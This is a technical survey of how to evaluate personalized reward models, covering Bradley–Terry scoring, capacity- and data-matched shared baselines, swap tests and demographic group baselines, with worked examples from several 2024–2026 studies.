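# Control baselines for personalized reward models: separating real personalization from general quality gains

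## What a personalization gain is and what else can produce one

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's responses, giving higher scores to those it predicts people will prefer. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person picks one of two or more responses to the same prompt. They use its scores to tune a language model (the kind of system behind a chatbot) or to choose among drafts of a reply. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score for every user. A personalized reward model also receives information about the user, so it can score the same response high for one person and low for another.

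Researchers usually judge both personalized and ordinary reward models by pairwise accuracy, the share of response pairs kept out of training in which the model scores the user's chosen response higher. Guessing gives 50%. If a personalized model reaches 70% and an ordinary one reaches 62%, some of the eight-point gain may well come from the information about the individual. But the personalized model usually differs from the ordinary one in other ways too, and each of these differences can raise accuracy without using any information about the user.

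### From scores to preferences

Most reward models rest on a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. *Users as Annotators* (2025) gives the formula in its usual form. Let response A have the hidden score a and response B the hidden score b. Then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = σ(a − b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% probability, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Adding ten to both scores changes nothing because only the gap matters, so a single score has no meaning by itself. Training looks for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable by minimizing −log σ(chosen score − rejected score) over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this is logistic regression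 on score differences. This is why reward models are judged on held-out pairs rather than on their raw scores.

*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the simplest case of disagreement, in which one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another prefers the reverse. A reward function shared by both users ends up giving the two answers nearly equal scores, which serves neither user. A shared model does better when the split is uneven. If 70 of 100 users prefer the formal answer, the best-fitting score gap is ln(0.7 / 0.3), about 0.85, and the model picks the formal answer for everyone, which is right for 70 users and wrong for 30. On any one pair, a shared model's accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of users in the majority, and a personalized model can improve on that only where users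 disagree. If 95 of 100 users agree, personalization can add at most five percentage points.

### Four ways to condition on a user

User conditioning is the part of a model's input or parameters that differs from user to user. It usually takes one of four forms.

A learned vector can stand for each user ID. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, tuned a language model in which every ID selects ten vectors that the system places in front of the prompt, as if they were ten extra words. Each user's vectors are a weighted mixture of components that all users share, and a user whom the model never met in training gets a generic set. (This system writes replies instead of scoring them, but the same device works in a reward model.)

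Fitted weights are more common in reward models proper. In *LoRe* (2025), short for low-rank reward modeling, a frozen model turns a prompt x and a response y into a long list of numbers, the embedding e(x, y). Training then finds a small set of reward directions V that all users share and a short list of weights w for each user. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, write the resulting reward for user u as r_u(x, y) = e(x, y)ᵀ V w_u. If one direction happened to track warmth and another brevity, the weights would measure how much this user cares about each. Using this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula makes the score gap specific to the user, and adding a new user means fitting only a handful of numbers. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) builds on the same idea and finds a new user's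 weights from their preferences on pairs selected by an uncertainty rule.

A reward model can use a user's history without being fitted to that user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) compares several personalized reward models, including GPO, which receives the user's earlier labelled comparisons as part of its input, and VPL, which uses an encoder to compress those comparisons into a single vector.

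The remaining form is a written profile. SynthesizeMe, in the same comparison, writes a persona from the user's comparisons and prompts a language model with it to judge between candidate responses. However, *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that simply inserting user profiles into reward models made them perform worse than they did with no profile.

### PRISM and Community Alignment

PRISM is one of two collections of human preferences that recur in this literature. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries. Participants filled in a survey about themselves, then talked with 21 language models on subjects they chose, some of them deliberately value-laden or controversial. They rated up to four responses to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a number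 from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two responses at each further turn. The dataset contains 68,371 ratings from 8,011 conversations. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the sample still skews White, Western and educated, and *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a rival dataset, repeats this criticism.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduced Community Alignment, a preference dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Later papers, including Eldagla and colleagues, describe it as a study of 15,000 people in five countries, but that figure comes from a separate survey in the 2025 paper. The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people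 judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how opinion splits on the same set of responses. They can't do this with PRISM, which has one person per prompt.

Whether a personalization gain appears depends on the responses being compared as well as the people judging them. Zhang and colleagues argue that language models answer so much alike that independently drawn responses rarely reveal differences in values. To check this, they had a GPT-4o judge choose whichever response to a PRISM prompt better fitted a given value, then trained models on those choices. When the responses were drawn independently, even from PRISM's original 21 models, the fine-tuned models beat the original model at close to chance level. When the responses were deliberately varied and came from a single model, the fine-tuned models won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o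 made the choices, the experiment tests the effect of the responses, not the tastes of PRISM's participants. A failure to find personal preferences in PRISM could therefore mean either that the participants agree or that the responses they compared were too similar to show their disagreements. Community Alignment uses the varied method for its candidate responses.

### Gains that do not come from the individual

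A personalized model often has more parameters than the model it beats. Per-user vectors, an encoder for histories and the layers that combine them all add trainable parameters, which can improve scoring for everyone. A capacity-matched baseline controls for this by using the same architecture and number of trainable parameters but no information about the user. For a model that reads ten vectors in front of the prompt, the baseline could use the same ten vectors for every user. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* gives four of the reward-model baselines the same parameter budget as its own ranker, about 2.8 million. That makes the comparison among personalized methods fair, but it does not show how a shared model with 2.8 million parameters would perform.

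Two models with the same number of parameters can still differ in capacity. In a LoRe-style model with eight directions and embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the directions have 32,768 parameters. But if all users have the same weights, the eight directions combine into one, which an ordinary reward head with 4,096 parameters could express. Most of the extra capacity in this family is available only when users' weights differ, so extra parameters are a weaker alternative explanation for a gain than they are in a deep network.

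Training data is probably the larger confound. An off-the-shelf reward model (the generic model) has never seen the preference data, while the personalized model has trained on thousands of pairs from the same people, with the same kinds of prompt and the same response style. Eldagla and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by fitting one reward direction shared by all users and comparing it with the pretrained reward head on a single split of each dataset. Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 70.5% on Community Alignment and from 59.0% to 63.3% on PRISM. A personalized model could therefore show the same gains over the generic model without any personalization.

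A shared model can learn something that looks like personalization. Kirk, Liu and colleagues note that different people tend to ask different things, so tuning on pooled preferences can teach a model which style suits which kind of prompt. If devout users ask most of the questions about prayer, a model that has learned how to answer those questions will please them, even without information about who is asking. The population baseline can therefore already include some of this gain, and a personalized model should have to beat it.

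A gain can also come from preferences that nearly everyone shares. In the *PRISM-X* experiment, in which 530 PRISM participants compared four models blind, each additional 100 characters in the opening response was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose it. Preference tuning lengthened those responses from an average of 306 characters to 355, both with and without user vectors. A personalized model can learn separately for each of a thousand users that the person likes fuller answers, and its accuracy will rise even though it has learned the same thing about all of them.

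Controlling for length alone is not enough. On 66,540 held-out pairs from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that word count predicted the preferred response 50.8% of the time, barely better than chance. The preferences people share differ between datasets, and a trained population baseline learns them without anyone having to guess what they are.

The way researchers build response pairs can also introduce shared cues. To train reward models, *PersonaFeedback* (2025) paired responses that a language model wrote with a persona in view, labeled as chosen, with responses written without the persona, labeled as rejected. A model could do well on such pairs by detecting whether a response addresses any persona at all. Eldagla and colleagues saw this risk in their own artificial data, where a model could have used one direction shared by all users to identify which persona a response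 was for, so they had every simulated user judge the same pool of responses.

Finally, a user's history contains information about topics as well as about the person. Someone whose last six articles were about football will probably read about football again, and another football fan's history would predict this just as well. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev et al., 2026) studied a language model that sorts news articles into categories with the help of a user's earlier articles. Replacing those articles with a random user's lowered accuracy sharply, but category labels without any article text reproduced 86% of that gap. The task was classification, not reward modeling, but the same mechanism applies wherever a history is part of the input.

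A user's history can help in an even more general way, as a worked example of the task. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method that selects records from a user's past. The method credits a record as personal only if it helps more than a comparable record on the same subject from other users, and the whole profile also works better than no profile. Without the second condition, a harmful profile could look personal merely because other users' records did more harm.

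The choice of "no profile" baseline also affects the measured gain. Researchers can take a model trained with histories and hide the history at evaluation, which is called a masked history, or they can train a separate model without histories. Romanova and colleagues did both. The user's own history added 4.8 points over the masked model but only 2.3 over the separately trained one. A model that always had a history in training does badly without one, and this accounts for part of the 4.8-point gain.

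### The ladder of baselines and the surviving share

These confounds suggest comparing a series of models, each adding one ingredient to the one before. The first is the generic model. The second is the population baseline, one shared model trained on the pooled preferences of all users. It should be data-matched (trained on the same examples as the personalized model) and capacity-matched as far as the architecture allows. The third is a group baseline, which adds the user's demographic group, such as country or age band, but nothing about the individual. The last is the personalized model. The accuracies in the table are invented to show the arithmetic.

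| Model | Accuracy (invented) | Gain over the row above | What the gain reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 62.0% | | |
| Population baseline | 68.0% | 6.0 points | matched data, extra capacity, shared tastes |
| Group baseline | 68.5% | 0.5 points | differences between demographic groups |
| Personalized model | 70.0% | 1.5 points | information about the individual beyond the group |

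The surviving share condenses this into one number:

surviving share = (personalized − population) / (personalized − generic).

In the hypothetical example, the share of the gain that depends on personalization is (70 − 68) / (70 − 62) = 2/8, or 25%. A single shared model would have produced the other six points. Of the two personalized points, half a point requires knowing only the user's group, so information about the individual accounts for 1.5 points, just under a fifth of the reported gain.

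The share is unreliable when the total gain, its denominator, is small. In an invented example, the generic model has an accuracy of 62.0%, the population baseline 62.3% and the personalized model 62.5%. The share is 40%, which sounds better than 25%, but it represents a gain of only 0.2 points. Noise is easily larger than that. When Romanova and colleagues repeated a training run with the same random seed, accuracy moved from 74.5% to 73.5%. The share can even be positive when the personalized model does worse than both the others, because the numerator and denominator are both negative. A share is worth computing only when the total gain clearly exceeds the variation between runs.

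A weak generic model lowers the surviving share, which is the personalized model's gain over the population baseline divided by its gain over the generic model. If the population baseline scores 68% and the personalized model 70%, the share is 2 / 18, or 11%, with a generic model at 52%, and 2 / 3, or 67%, with a generic model at 67%. The user's information contributes the same 2 points in both cases, but a reader who sees only the shares would think its contribution had grown sixfold. Weak reference models can occur by accident. Eldagla and colleagues report that the public code for LoRe took its reference direction from an internal layer of the pretrained model instead of the trained scoring head, so they replaced it before comparing anything. The safest practice is to report the gain over the population baseline in points next to the share.

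A poorly tuned population baseline inflates the surviving share by leaving too much of the gain to the personalized model. Weak baselines have been a problem in the neighbouring field of recommender systems. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of neural recommenders in which well-tuned simple methods beat 11 of the 12 that the auditors could reproduce. The surviving share also includes whatever a history contributes through its topic, because the population baseline has no history in its input. For models that read histories, the share is therefore an upper estimate of what the individual's preferences contribute.

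People are not perfectly consistent, which limits how accurately any reward model can predict their preferences. In *PRISM-X*, participants ranked their highest-rated model first in the same trial 68.8% of the time. They were choosing among four models, so the figure does not carry over to pairwise accuracy, but with this kind of inconsistency, two points over a good baseline may be a fair part of what there is to gain.

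### Why passing a swap test is not enough

Many papers support a claim of personalization with a swap test, which replaces each user's information with another user's and measures how far accuracy drops. The swap is done after training, since a model trained on consistently swapped identities would learn the swapped ones. A drop shows that the model responds to whose information it receives, but not that the information improves its predictions.

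Suppose a population model knows the population's average taste exactly, and let that average be zero. A particular user's true taste deviates from it by d, which has mean zero and variance s across users. The personalized model estimates d from limited data as d + e, where the error e has mean zero and variance t and is independent of d. The swap test draws another user at random, whose deviation is d′ and whose estimate is d′ + e′. The expected squared errors are as follows.

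- The personalized model predicts d + e where the truth is d. The difference is e, and the expected squared error is t.
- The population model predicts 0 where the truth is d. The expected squared error is s.
- After a swap, the model predicts d′ + e′ where the truth is d. The difference is d′ + e′ − d, and because the three terms are independent their variances add up to 2s + t.

The penalty for swapping is (2s + t) − t = 2s, which doesn't depend on the estimation error t. Swapping therefore increases the error whenever users differ at all, however noisy the individual estimates are. The gain over the population model is s − t, which is positive only when users differ by more than the model errs in estimating them. With s = 1 and t = 1.5, the personalized model's error rises from 1.5 to 3.5 after the swap, so it passes the test easily, even though the population model has a lower error of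 1.0.

Much of this depends on the amount of data per user. Suppose t is 1.5 with 20 comparisons per user and is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons. At 30 comparisons, t is 1.0 and the personalized model ties; with more, it wins. The swap penalty is 2 throughout, so the test gives the same result whether the personalized model is useful or useless.

A personalized model can also avoid the loss by shrinking its estimates. Multiplying each estimate by s / (s + t), which is 0.4 here, reduces the error to st / (s + t) = 0.6, lower than either alternative. Methods that penalize large individual deviations during training aim for this effect. The right amount of shrinkage depends on s and t, which nobody knows in advance. The calculation also uses squared error, while pairwise accuracy depends only on whether the sign of a score gap is right, so it does not predict the change in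 accuracy in percentage points.

The swap penalty also depends on which other user is chosen. If the two users' deviations have correlation ρ, the penalty shrinks to 2s(1 − ρ), so some researchers, including Romanova and colleagues, grade their swaps by how similar the other user is. A small penalty after a swap with a similar user may mean only that the two people want the same things.

Zheng and colleagues apply this distinction to recommender systems, where they found personalized weights that passed the swap test but performed worse than a single shared weight. They measure an identifiability gap, the drop in performance after a swap, and a utility gap, the gain over the best model without the personal component. They accept a claim of personalization only if the utility gap is positive. A utility gap of zero may mean that users agree or that the method can't detect their differences.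 A positive control, in which researchers plant a known difference between users in the data, helps to tell these apart.

The balance between s and t has a formal counterpart in federated learning, where many devices train models without sharing their raw data. *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) considers m clients with N examples in total. It compares how far the clients' ideal models lie from a common centre, which corresponds to s, with m / N, the order of the error a client makes when it learns only from its own examples, which corresponds to t. One shared model has the best worst-case error rate that any method can reach when the first quantity is below m / N, and separate training does when it is above. The theorem holds for well-behaved loss functions, assumes that clients have roughly equal amounts of data and ignores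 constant factors, so blends of the two could still do better in practice. Chen and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the threshold, which is to train both the shared and the separate models, compare their errors on test data, and keep whichever does better.

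## Personalized methods compared with one shared reward model

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, trained shared reward models, separate reward models and several methods that combine the two on the same preference datasets. Of the eight methods in their results, six use information about the user. The two that do not personalize are an off-the-shelf reward model, which is the generic model in this comparison, and "Vanilla RM", a single shared model fine-tuned on everyone's preferences.

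- Individual RM trains a separate model for each user on that user's comparisons alone.
- Conditional RM is one model that receives the user's ID as text in front of the prompt.
- RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) looks up the three past comparisons most relevant to the prompt and asks a language model to predict the user's choice from them.
- VPL and GPO read a user's past comparisons in the ways the previous section described.
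- Personalized RM learns a vector for each user ID. Its training loss has two terms, one that uses the user's own vector and one that uses a generic vector common to all users.

Most of the trained models start from LLaMA-2-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters.

The three datasets differ mainly in how much their users disagree. In P-SOUPS, GPT-4 made the choices for six simulated users with opposed tastes, such as one who wants concise answers and one who wants exhaustive ones. In TL;DR, people chose between summaries of Reddit posts, and Dong and colleagues kept the five most active annotators. In Personal-LLM, eight existing reward models serve as the users. Dong and colleagues found that each user's choices match the majority vote 51–59% of the time on P-SOUPS, 81–87% on TL;DR and 33–93% on Personal-LLM.

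The table gives pairwise accuracy with the largest training sets, which had 100,000 comparisons for Personal-LLM, 35,000 for TL;DR and 50,000 for P-SOUPS.

| Method | Personal-LLM | TL;DR | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic model | 62% | 65% | 51% |
| Shared model (Vanilla RM) | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| RAG | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| Conditional RM | 72% | 61% | 50% |
| VPL | 74% | 64% | 62% |
| GPO | 81% | 59% | 51% |
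| Individual RM | 86% | 62% | 80% |
| Personalized RM | 88% | 68% | 86% |

Personalized RM beat the shared model by 14 points on Personal-LLM, 4 on TL;DR and 37 on P-SOUPS. On Personal-LLM it beat the generic model by 26 points, so 54% of that gain remains when the shared model is the baseline. On the other two datasets the share is above 100%, because the shared model scored slightly below the generic one. This is expected on P-SOUPS, where users have opposing preferences that leave a shared model almost nothing to learn. On TL;DR it suggests that the shared model was a weak baseline, since it trained on 35,000 comparisons and still scored below a reward model that had never trained on them.

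The majority-vote figures are more useful here than the surviving share, because they cap the accuracy of any shared model. No P-SOUPS user agrees with the majority on more than 59% of pairs, so a shared model of any size would average at most 59%. Personalized RM reached 86%, and extra capacity cannot explain a gap of at least 27 points above the cap. On TL;DR, a shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time, but the trained one reached 64%. (The cap is somewhat high, because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority.) A model could therefore gain many points on TL;DR without any information about individual annotators, and Personalized RM's 4-point gain could have come this way. TL;DR is the only one of the three datasets with human judges.

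Dong and colleagues' results for individual users appear to include an accidental capacity control. On Personal-LLM, VPL's accuracy equals the shared model's to two decimals for all eight users. Unless this is a copying error, VPL's extra encoder had no effect on accuracy and the method had collapsed into a shared model. Averages can also hide poor results for individual users. User 8 agrees with the majority only 33% of the time, and the shared model predicts this user's choices with 35% accuracy. Personalized RM raises that to 57%, but a model trained on user 8 alone reaches 71%.

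A shared baseline is just as necessary for measuring the harms of personalization. Dong and colleagues report a "personalization tax", a loss of safety and reasoning ability after fine-tuning a reward model on individual preferences. The starting model scored 92% on the safety questions of RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Per-user fine-tuning on P-SOUPS lowered this to 82%, but training a shared model on the same dataset lowered it to 70%. Most of the loss probably comes from the P-SOUPS data, which include a user who wants unfriendly answers, and personalization seems to have limited it.

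### What a per-user baseline measures

The headline gain of "up to 6%" in the eight-method study is Personalized RM's improvement over Individual RM, which trains a separate model for each user. Personalized RM beat it by 2 points on Personal-LLM and by 6 on each of the other two datasets. Both methods have information about the user, so the difference between them measures the benefit of pooling data across users. Testing whether information about the user helps at all requires a comparison with a shared model.

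The squared-error calculation from the previous section shows how far apart the two answers can be. The shared model's error was s (the variance in users' tastes), the per-user model's was t (the estimation error) and the best blend's was st / (s + t). Subtracting gives the blend's two gains:

- over the per-user model, t − st / (s + t) = t² / (s + t);
- over the shared model, s − st / (s + t) = s² / (s + t).

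With s = 1 and t = 1.5, the blend gains 0.9 over the per-user model and 0.4 over the shared one. If all users want the same thing, s is zero, and the blend gains t over the per-user model but nothing over the shared one. A method can therefore show a large gain over per-user models even when users have no individual tastes. With plenty of data per user, t approaches zero, so the gain over the per-user model approaches zero and the gain over the shared model approaches s.

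In Dong and colleagues' results on TL;DR, where annotators mostly agree, the per-user models did worse than the shared model (62% against 64%), so they were easy to beat. The ranking also changed with the amount of data. With only 1,000 TL;DR comparisons, the shared model scored 59%, ahead of Personalized RM (57%) and the per-user models (56%). On P-SOUPS, the per-user models scored 74% against Personalized RM's 55% with 1,000 comparisons, but 79% against 83% with 10,000.

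### Three comparisons with a shared model

Other papers compare their methods with a shared model directly, but the personalized and shared models differ in more than the user's information. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, introduced the two-term loss that Personalized RM uses. Their main version, P-DPO, tunes a language model instead of a reward model. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* presents PReF, a weighted mix of shared base reward functions. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, propose P-TTT, a form of test-time training that changes the model's weights slightly for each user at the moment of prediction.

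| Study | Backbone | What the personalized model adds | Training data | Gain over the shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (P-DPO) | GPT-J 6B, Tulu 7B, Llama 3 8B | Ten vectors per user in front of the prompt, plus ten generic ones | The same comparisons for both models | 32 points on planted tastes; 62–66% of judged answers on PRISM |
| *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (PReF) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Five or seven extra base functions, and six or eight weights per user | The same simulated choices, plus a few answers from each new user for PReF only | 10–15% in AUC-ROC |
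| Wang and colleagues (P-TTT) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Llama 3.2 1B | One learned projection; the user-specific changes are computed, not trained | The same target pairs, plus four labelled past comparisons per example for P-TTT only | 6 to 26 points |

P-DPO builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. Let A be the response that the user chose, B the rejected one, π the model in training and π₀ the model it started from. For user u, define

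gap(u) = β · [log(π(A | x, u) / π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x, u) / π₀(B | x))].

This gap does the job of the score difference a − b in the Bradley–Terry formula. It is large when training has raised the probability of A by more than that of B. P-DPO then minimizes

−α · log σ(gap(u)) − (1 − α) · log σ(gap(0)),

where "user 0" stands for the generic vectors. The second term uses the same comparisons with the identity removed, so the generic vectors learn what users have in common and can serve people whom the model has never met. In the main experiments α is 0.5. In one version of the method, each user's vectors are the generic ones plus a personal offset. At 4,096 numbers per vector, ten vectors come to about 41,000 trainable numbers per user. These are additional to the LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable weights attached to a frozen model) that the shared DPO model also has.

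Li and colleagues first compared a shared DPO model with the personalized P-DPO on data from the ten most active TL;DR annotators, relabelled so that seven always prefer the longer summary and three always prefer the shorter one. The shared model picked the right summary for these annotators 58.9% of the time and P-DPO 91.0%. Of the test comparisons, 3,371 came from the seven majority annotators and 1,550 from the other three, so the best a shared model could do is always choose the longer summary, which would score 68.5%. At least 22.5 points of P-DPO's 32.1-point advantage therefore require information about the user. The other 9.6 could have come from a better shared model.

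This experiment also includes a partial control for capacity. For annotators outside the training set, P-DPO used ten generic vectors that are the same for everyone. It scored 55.34%, against 55.37% for the shared DPO model, so the extra vectors did not improve the score.

The result on real PRISM conversations is harder to interpret. GPT-4o played each user, with the person's profile and other choices in its prompt, and preferred P-DPO's answers to the shared model's in 62–66% of 76 cases. A tie counted as a win for both sides, so 50% is not the break-even point, and with 76 cases the standard error is more than five points. Ten of the 20 test users had never appeared in training. For them, P-DPO had only generic vectors and the written profile, which the shared model also received, so any advantage on these ten came from something other than learned individual tastes. Li and colleagues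 don't report results for these users separately. Without the written profiles, P-DPO won 51% of the same 76 cases, but 65% of a larger sample of 256 turns from 70 users.

PReF has the best-matched baseline of the three. Its shared model uses the same hyperparameters but one base function instead of six or eight, and every algorithm got the same number of tuning runs, only eight. The metric is AUC-ROC, the probability that the model ranks a random pair where the user preferred the first response above a random pair where the user preferred the second, so guessing gives 50%. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, PReF scored 10–15% higher than the shared model.

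GPT-4o simulated the users in these experiments, and the data contain a lot of disagreement by design. In one dataset, each of 84 users has two traits drawn from opposed pairs such as verbose and concise. The other starts from PRISM, but the researchers kept only controversial prompts, rewrote responses to suit randomly chosen users, and told GPT-4o not to focus on which response was better in general. The 10–15% is a fair measure of what PReF can recover when tastes differ this much, but it is weak evidence of how much real users' tastes differ.

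The same paper's test with people has no matched control. Twenty-eight volunteers each answered 15 comparisons and then chose between GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a personalized one, which won 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57.4–76.6%). The system made the personalized answer by rewriting the ordinary one in many random styles and picking the rewrite that best suited the volunteer's estimated weights. The ordinary answer went through no such selection. The volunteers were graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, who may well share some tastes. A control that picked the best rewrite for the average volunteer would have shown how much of the 17 points above an even split came from tailoring answers to the individual.

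P-TTT takes four of the user's past comparisons and applies one update for each to selected weight matrices W inside the model:

W ← W + η · v · (k⁺ − k⁻)ᵀ.

Here k⁺ and k⁻ are the model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected responses, v is a direction associated with high reward, and η is a step size. After the updates, a new response that resembles the ones the user chose tends to score higher. The paper's headline gain of 5.85 points is over the strongest competing personalized method. The gains over the shared model (labeled BTL in the paper) are about 25 points on UF-P-2 (two simulated users, one who values helpfulness and one who values honesty), 6 on UF-P-4 (four such users) and 12 on PersonalLLM.

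The size of those gains depends on a shared baseline that scored between 48.8% and 50.0% on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, which is about chance. That is plausible for UF-P-2, which has two users with opposed preferences, but odd for PersonalLLM, whose 100 training users are different mixtures of the same ten reward models and should agree fairly often. Dong and colleagues' shared model scored 74% on their eight-user version of PersonalLLM. Either Wang and colleagues' version consists mostly of pairs that divide the users evenly, or their shared model failed to learn. The paper does not establish which, and if the model failed to learn, much of the 12-point gain would be due to the weak baseline.

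There is better evidence that P-TTT's gain does not come from updating weights alone. Wang and colleagues trained a variant that also updates its weights on the same four comparisons, but with a rule borrowed from ordinary language modelling that ignores which response the user chose. On Qwen it scored 50.1%, 58.2% and 50.0% on the three datasets, close to the shared model's 49.9%, 58.4% and 48.8%. They also reversed the labels on past comparisons in cases where the reversal should change the answer. P-TTT changed its prediction 78% of the time, compared with 14% for a model that reads the comparisons as text.

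### How to match capacity and data

How to build a capacity-matched baseline depends on how the model conditions on the user.

If a personalized model learns vectors for each user, the control replaces them with one set of vectors shared by all users, trained with the same loss, comparisons, and number of steps. If the control beats the plain shared model, the extra vectors have improved scoring in general. Any further gain from the personalized model depends on users having different vectors. For models like PReF, this control is almost the same as the plain shared model, because PReF's base functions, like LoRe's directions, collapse into one when every user has the same weights.

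If a model has an encoder or adapter that reads the user's history, the baseline keeps that module but gives it no information about the user. The simplest option is to feed it the same history for everyone, but then the model can't use the history to memorize training examples. Wang and colleagues found that giving a model four past comparisons as text raised its training accuracy on UF-P-2 from 48% to 97%, while its test accuracy was only 53%, 3 points above the shared model's. They suggest that the model relied on shortcuts in the old prompts and responses. One likely shortcut is memorization. Each training example came with four comparisons drawn from a pool of 100, which allows almost four million combinations, so the draw nearly identifies the example. A closer baseline would therefore draw four comparisons in the same way but label them at random, so that the model could memorize just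 as easily but would learn nothing about the user.

The third control assigns users to clusters at random and trains one vector per cluster. Unlike a constant vector, it also matches the personalized model's freedom to fit different parts of the data differently. Random clusters still carry a little information about their users, because each cluster's vector reflects the average taste of its members. In the earlier notation, a cluster of n users has n times the data of one user, and its expected error for any member is s(1 − 1/n) + t/n. This is lower than the shared model's error s by (s − t)/n, which is 1/n of the gain from fitting each user separately. If 1,500 PRISM participants were split into ten random clusters, n would be 150 and the clusters should recover less than 1% of that gain, so any larger improvement would point to capacity. With the six P-SOUPS users in three clusters, the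 control would recover half of the individual gain, which would make it useless.

The baseline's training data needs similarly careful matching. Dong and colleagues describe the shared model as trained on labels aggregated across users, for example by majority vote, whereas the personalized models train on each user's own labels. A data-matched baseline would train on the individual labels, since a majority vote gives a 60–40 split and a unanimous choice the same label. P-TTT's labelled past comparisons come from a pool of 100 pairs that Wang and colleagues excluded from the training targets, so the shared model should receive those pairs as ordinary training examples. For PReF, the shared model could train on the same number of extra answers from randomly chosen users. Ten answers would hardly change a model trained on thousands, but the check takes very little work.

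None of the four papers trained a constant-vector or random-cluster baseline. PReF comes closest because its single-function model is nearly equivalent to a constant vector. Li and colleagues describe a user model that gives everyone the same vectors, but they run only the version with empty vectors, which is ordinary DPO. Li and colleagues' test of the generic vectors and Wang and colleagues' altered update rule are partial substitutes, and both suggest that added capacity contributes little on data with planted disagreement. Neither result is strong evidence about human preferences, where the gains over a shared model are smaller and a small capacity effect would matter more.

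### When a judge scores the text

Capacity and data are harder to match when the personalized system writes responses and a judge rates them, as in P-DPO's PRISM test. A judge can mistake a better answer for a more personal one. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?*, Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked language models to infer a persona, a one-sentence description of someone who would prefer a given response, for both the chosen and rejected responses in existing preference data. They used Llama 3.1 405B to add personas to about 3,800 training examples, then trained Llama 3.1 8B to write answers that suit a given persona. For personas inferred from rejected responses, judged personalization was 66% higher on average than for a model trained with ordinary DPO and given a persona only at test time. Eight people who wrote 144 personas of their own also found the persona-trained model's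 answers better suited to them.

Much of this improvement may be real, since the new model was trained to follow personas and the DPO model was not. But the personas also carry information about quality that has little to do with any one user. On one dataset, words such as "meticulous" and "diverse" were typical of personas for chosen responses, and "concise" and "to-the-point" of personas for rejected ones. A model trained on these personas, which a much larger model wrote, learns what most annotators like. Balepur and colleagues compare the procedure to knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one. If judged quality rises together with judged personalization, it is impossible to tell from the two ratings alone which caused the other. Training a third model on the same personas, shuffled among the prompts, would keep the vocabulary and the extra text but remove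 the match between persona and response.

Gains in reward model accuracy also may not improve the generated text. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis* found that personalized reward methods whose accuracy differed by 20 points produced output of nearly identical quality. A gain over a well-matched shared model therefore shows that the personalized model predicts a user's choices better, but finding out whether it also gives the user better answers requires evaluating the answers.

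## Demographic groups as a step between the population and the individual

Comparison with a well-matched shared model shows whether information about users helps, but not which information. Suppose a personalized model correctly predicts that a 68-year-old user will dislike jokes in answers to medical questions. It may have learned this from her own choices or from those of other users in their sixties. A group baseline can distinguish these cases because its input includes her age but none of her choices. If it predicts her choices as well as the personalized model does, group information explains the gain, and a developer could get the same gain from a short sign-up form without keeping anyone's history.

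The opposite mistake is also possible. A model that receives age, gender, race and education may seem to have learned how demographic groups judge, when it has only used the combination of attributes to identify a person whose answers were in its training data.

Most of the careful evidence on both mistakes comes from a related task, annotator modeling, in which a model predicts how a particular person will label a text, for example as toxic or harmless. Like a personalized reward model, an annotator model combines a text with information about a person.

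### Why a real group difference may predict little

Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men each choose between a formal and a casual answer, and 600 of the women but only 450 of the men choose the formal one. The gap of 15 percentage points is almost seven standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. A population baseline picks the formal answer for everyone and is right for 1,050 people, or 52.5%. A group baseline picks the formal answer for women and the casual one for men, and is right for 1,150 people, or 57.5%, but still wrong for 850. Gender accounts for only about 2% of the variance in people's choices.

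Now suppose 700 women and 550 men choose the formal answer. The gap is still 15 points, but most people in both groups prefer the formal answer, so both baselines pick it for everyone and score 62.5%. A difference between groups raises pairwise accuracy only when their majorities prefer different answers.

Inferring what an individual will do from their group's average behaviour is the ecological fallacy, a problem that goes back to a 1950 paper by Robinson. Group averages are still useful for questions about groups. Wan, Kim and Kang (2023), in *Everyone's Voice Matters*, found that annotators' demographics help predict how much they will disagree about a text. This result does not show that demographics predict what any one annotator will say.

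### Group layers in a toxicity model

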